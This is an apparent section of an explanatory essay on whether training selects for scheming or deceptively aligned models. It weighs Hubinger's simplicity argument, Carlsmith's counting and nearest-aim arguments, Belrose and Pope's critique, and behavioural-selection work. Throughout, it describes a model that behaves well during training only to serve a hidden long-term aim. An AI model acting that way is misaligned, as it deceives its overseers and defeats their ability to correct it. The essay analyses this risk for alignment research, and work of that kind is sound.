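In his 2022 talk, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. He cited grokking, in which networks eventually settle on an exact algorithm, and the match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. Both results come from small networks, and the match did not hold when the labels were partly random.

For this case, he imagines a model made up of knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and an aim. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in how much information the weights need to specify the aim. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the developers' aim, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a correct pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can have the simplest possible long-term aim, and the description of that aim stays the same length however complicated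 the developers' aim is. So if training favours short descriptions, it should favour deception once the developers' aim is complicated enough.

A preference for fast computation would have the opposite effect, because a deceptively aligned model has to work out each time that behaving well serves its aim. Hubinger doubts that this would help much. He cites an experiment in which the smallest translation network that could fit its training data did worst on new data, and concludes that selecting for speed leads to poor generalisation. But a network's size is only a rough guide to how many reasoning steps it carries out.

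The evidence for simplicity bias does not transfer easily to aims. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity bias are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. Experiments on simplicity bias have measured other things, such as the rank of a matrix or whether a network relies on the easiest feature in an image, so their results apply to the length of an aim's description only by analogy.

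Singular learning theory would replace description length with the LLC, which researchers can estimate. If two solutions have equal training loss, the free-energy formula makes the one with the lower LLC more probable by a factor of nᵈ, where n is the number of training examples and d is the difference between the LLCs. With a million examples and a difference of 10, that factor is 10⁶⁰. However, the advantage would disappear if the favoured solution's loss were just 0.00014 higher, so even a tiny increase in loss from a schemer's extra reasoning could matter. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare the LLCs of models that have the same loss but known, different aims. Even then, SGD may behave differently, because the formula describes Bayesian sampling.

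### Counting aims

Carlsmith also discusses an argument that seems to require less knowledge of what SGD favours. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific aim, whereas a very wide range of long-term aims could motivate scheming. Most possible models with high reward are therefore schemers, so SGD should select a schemer, other things being equal. He finds a looser version more convincing, in which the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight.

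*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, the result is more likely to be an X than a Y, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples, and almost all of these are useless on other pairs. Networks trained on this task generalise anyway. SGD could also reach bad solutions. In an experiment they cite, it found a classifier with 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though there were nearby weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did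 little better than chance on new data.

They argue that counting arguments treat every possibility as equally likely, and that nothing about training justifies this assumption. The answer also depends on how you divide the possibilities. If the only options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", treating them as equally likely gives any event a probability of one half.

Hubinger and other commenters on the essay defended a corrected version of the argument, which counts the weight settings or programs that produce a function. As in the example with 20 switches, more of them produce a simple rule than a memorised set of answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

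The same weighting applies to aims. If specifying an aim takes k bits, its share of the settings is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the developers' aim takes 20 bits and each alternative takes 35. A thousand alternatives together have about a thirtieth of the share of the developers' aim, while a million have about 30 times its share. The comparison depends on both the number of alternatives and how many bits each takes, and nobody knows either for a real model. The corrected argument avoids the absurd prediction, but it now depends on what SGD favours, as Hubinger's simplicity argument does.

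In CoinRun, countless strange aims would fit the levels with randomly placed coins, yet agents trained on a few such levels learned to seek the coin. This is good evidence against the idea that training almost always produces a wrong aim. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a model that can scheme could do well on those levels with almost any long-term aim.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model stores its aim in a separate place. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and in their view there is no further fact about which of the two it is after. They expect training to produce habits that depend on context, because a general planner with an interchangeable aim is inefficient. The mismatch between the two parts of the CoinRun agent fits this view. If it is right, Hubinger's comparison of aims by length has little to do with real networks, though an agent guided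 by habits can still run past the coin.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" puts the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This estimate depends partly on claims about which functions networks tend to learn. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But language models can reverse an answer when someone adds "not" to a question, so this tendency is weak evidence about scheming.

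### The nearest aim

Another of Carlsmith's arguments starts with a model that understands training but has an aim that does not yet earn the highest reward. SGD changes the aim until the model earns that reward, and probably stops at the nearest aim that works. Since so many aims could motivate scheming, one of them may be closer to the model's starting aim than the aim the developers intended.

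Having more suitable aims brings the nearest one closer, but how much closer depends on the number of dimensions. If M suitable aims were scattered evenly around the starting point in N dimensions, the nearest would typically be closer than a single aim would be by a factor of M^(1/N). For a million aims, this factor is 100 in three dimensions but only 1.014 in 1,000 dimensions. In a space with many relevant dimensions, the number of suitable aims alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a scheming aim nearby. If turning a proxy into a long-term aim really took only a small change to the weights, that would be a better reason.

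Training also does not always stop at the nearest solution. In the X-ray network with two weights, gradient descent from zero reaches the nearest solution, but the simplified Adam ends up further away. In the most relevant evidence from language models, fine-tuning on bad medical advice led to the broadly harmful solution, which needed a smaller change than the narrow one. This supports the general idea that training is more likely to reach nearby solutions, but the experiments did not test whether the models had long-term aims.

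### Selection by behaviour

More recent work starts from behaviour instead of counts or distances. According to Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, we should expect AIs to have motivations that training selects because of the behaviour they lead to. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, have a mixture of habits that depend on context, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these can lead to highly rewarded behaviour, so the principle rules out motivations that training would penalise, but which of the rest a model acquires still depends on the kinds of preference that Hubinger and Carlsmith try to estimate.

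A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motivations. If a language model arrives at a new aim by reasoning in text, its weights need not change, so measuring the loss around them could miss the new aim.

*From personas to intentions* calls for methods that can distinguish rival accounts of a model's motivations, especially in rare situations unlike those in training. Langosco and colleagues could do this in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the wall. For a language model, researchers would first have to think of a situation where the rival aims lead to different actions.
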